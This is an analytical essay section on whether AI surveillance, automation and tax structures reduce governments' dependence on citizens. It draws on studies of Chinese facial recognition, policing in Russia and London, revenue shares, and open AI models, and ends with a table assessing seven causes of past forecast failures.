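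### Surveillance in China

China probably uses AI surveillance more widely than any other country. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is the best study of its effects. They collected 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local police bought significantly more facial-recognition technology and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

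Beraja and his co-authors used the weather to test whether the purchases worked, because people protest less when it rains. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than in other places. This is better evidence than comparing the number of protests before and after the police bought cameras, because a local government cannot choose the weather.

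The study has two weaknesses. Its data on unrest came from news reports, so censorship could make a city look calmer than it was. A government that buys cameras may also hire more informers, so the effect attributed to the cameras could come from the informers.

Under Kuran's model of protest, surveillance might prevent protests without a large security force. If the police can use cameras and phone records to find and arrest the first person willing to protest, nobody follows, and the government never has to ask soldiers to fire on a crowd. However, the police would have to identify the right person.

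The political scientist Xu Xu found signs that surveillance also makes governments less generous. He compared Chinese counties before and after they received the Golden Shield, an earlier digital police system. Afterwards, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a ruler who cannot tell opponents from supporters has to keep everyone fairly content, and that surveillance lets the ruler arrest the opponents instead.

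Xu's finding matters to the forecasts about AI because it shows one group of governments giving people less once it had a cheaper way to control them, but it does not show that those governments no longer needed people. China has about two million police officers. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimates that roughly 1 per cent of the population, or more than ten million people, inform for the authorities. Pei argues that this network, more than any technology, makes Chinese surveillance effective.

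Censorship also takes many people. A Chinese newspaper reported in 2013 that about two million people monitored online opinion for the government and companies. In 2018 the news app Toutiao said it would increase its reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000 after the government criticised its content. Language models can probably do much of this work now, but nobody outside China has reliable figures on how many reviewers the models have replaced.

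Chinese people still protest. In November 2022 crowds in several cities demanded an end to strict pandemic controls, and some called for the Communist Party to give up power. Police used phone data and cameras to find participants afterwards, but the government dropped most of the controls within weeks, partly because of the protests and partly because the virus was already spreading fast. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor recorded nearly 1,400 protests and other acts of dissent in the third quarter of 2025, about 45 per cent more than a year earlier. Most concerned local grievances such as unpaid wages, and surveillance may be better at stopping a national movement than local protests.

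### Police in Russia and Britain

Russia uses facial recognition in the Moscow metro against opponents of the government. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases in 2023 and found that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police sometimes detained people on their way to a demonstration.

An officer still had to make each arrest, and Russia does not have enough officers. The interior minister said in 2025 that his ministry was about 170,000 people short, partly because other employers, including the army, pay more. The shortage would matter less to the government if cameras could replace officers.

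Police in London used facial recognition cameras to scan more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, and made 962 arrests as a result. No number of constables could have compared that many passers-by with a list of suspects. The cameras changed whom the police arrested more than how many officers London needed.

Earlier forecasts failed partly because an atomic bomb could not identify a strike's organisers. These cases weaken that reason, since a camera network can help to identify them. But the police sent to arrest the organisers can still refuse, and no government is known to have replaced its police with machines on a large scale.

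### Taxes

Rich countries still get most of their revenue from people. On average across the OECD, social security contributions and personal income tax each bring in about a quarter of tax revenue, and value added tax brings in another fifth. Taxes on company profits bring in about 12 per cent.

In the United States, personal income tax supplied about 51 per cent of federal revenue in 2025 and payroll taxes about 33 per cent. Wages make up roughly two-thirds of the income that Americans report on their tax returns. If they bear a proportional share of the income tax, work supplies about

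$$\left(0.51 \times \tfrac{2}{3}\right) + 0.33 \approx 0.67$$

or two-thirds of federal revenue. The true share is probably somewhat different, because the government taxes different kinds of income at different rates.

A government that taxes wages more heavily than profits loses revenue when AI moves income from workers to companies. If it takes 30 per cent of wages and 20 per cent of profits, moving a tenth of national income from wages to profits cuts its revenue by 1 per cent of national income. This gives the government a reason to protect wages, though it could also raise the tax on profits and become less dependent on workers.

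Ireland has moved partly in this direction without AI. Company taxes made up more than a quarter of its tax revenue in 2024, even excluding a large one-off payment from Apple, and ten companies paid more than half of those taxes. Irish voters have kept their power, but like Norwegians, they still do the country's work.

China relies less than the United States on taxing pay directly. Personal income tax brings in about 8 per cent of its tax revenue, although workers and employers also pay social insurance, and consumers bear much of the value added tax. A Chinese government that could tax highly automated companies would therefore need to change its tax system less than an American one would.

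According to Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments because workers with other job offers can demand better wages and conditions. His plan would also keep more people in jobs where a strike is disruptive.

### Open models

Open models, which anyone can download and run, could give citizens and small states some protection if they stay close to the best models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open models were about three months behind on average. In late 2026 the best open models are Chinese and still some months behind the strongest models on sale. The real gap is larger because the leading companies also have unreleased models.

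A small country, a newspaper or a union can run an open model on its own computers without fear that a foreign company will cut it off. But the supply of open models depends on Chinese companies continuing to give theirs away, and on their government allowing it.

Access to computing power may matter more than access to models. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year. Open models cost less to run, but few unions could spend anything close to that on each organiser.

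Small states also lack computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its sample of large AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent. The sample covered only a fraction of the world's total, but few other countries have anything comparable. Open models therefore help weaker groups more with planning and information than with competing to run the most AI. In war these models have more effect when combined with cheap drones, which Ukraine has used to hold off a much larger army.

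### Which causes of failure still hold

None of the seven causes that defeated the earlier forecasts has disappeared, but two are weaker than before.

| Cause of past failure | Late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machines needed more people than expected | Weakened | About 20 people with Maven matched a targeting staff of 2,000, but aircraft, ships and most of DeepMind's code changes still need people |
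| Cheap weapons spread alongside expensive ones | Intact | Drones are cheap and open models are only months behind, though computing power is concentrated |
| Governing took more than the ability to destroy | Weakened | Facial recognition helps police find individuals and seems to reduce unrest in China, but millions of officers and informers still do the rest |
| Displaced workers found other work | Intact | The American economy outside white-collar work added 4.4 million jobs, though young office workers are doing worse |
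| Rivals built the same machines, so numbers mattered again | Intact | Russia and Ukraine both have drones, and both are short of willing soldiers |
| Enforcers could refuse orders | Intact | People still make the arrests in China, Russia and Britain, and soldiers in Madagascar changed sides in 2025 |
| People kept rights after the need for them faded | Intact, but untested without that need | American voters removed the president's party from control of Congress in November 2026, while the government still got about two-thirds of its revenue from work |
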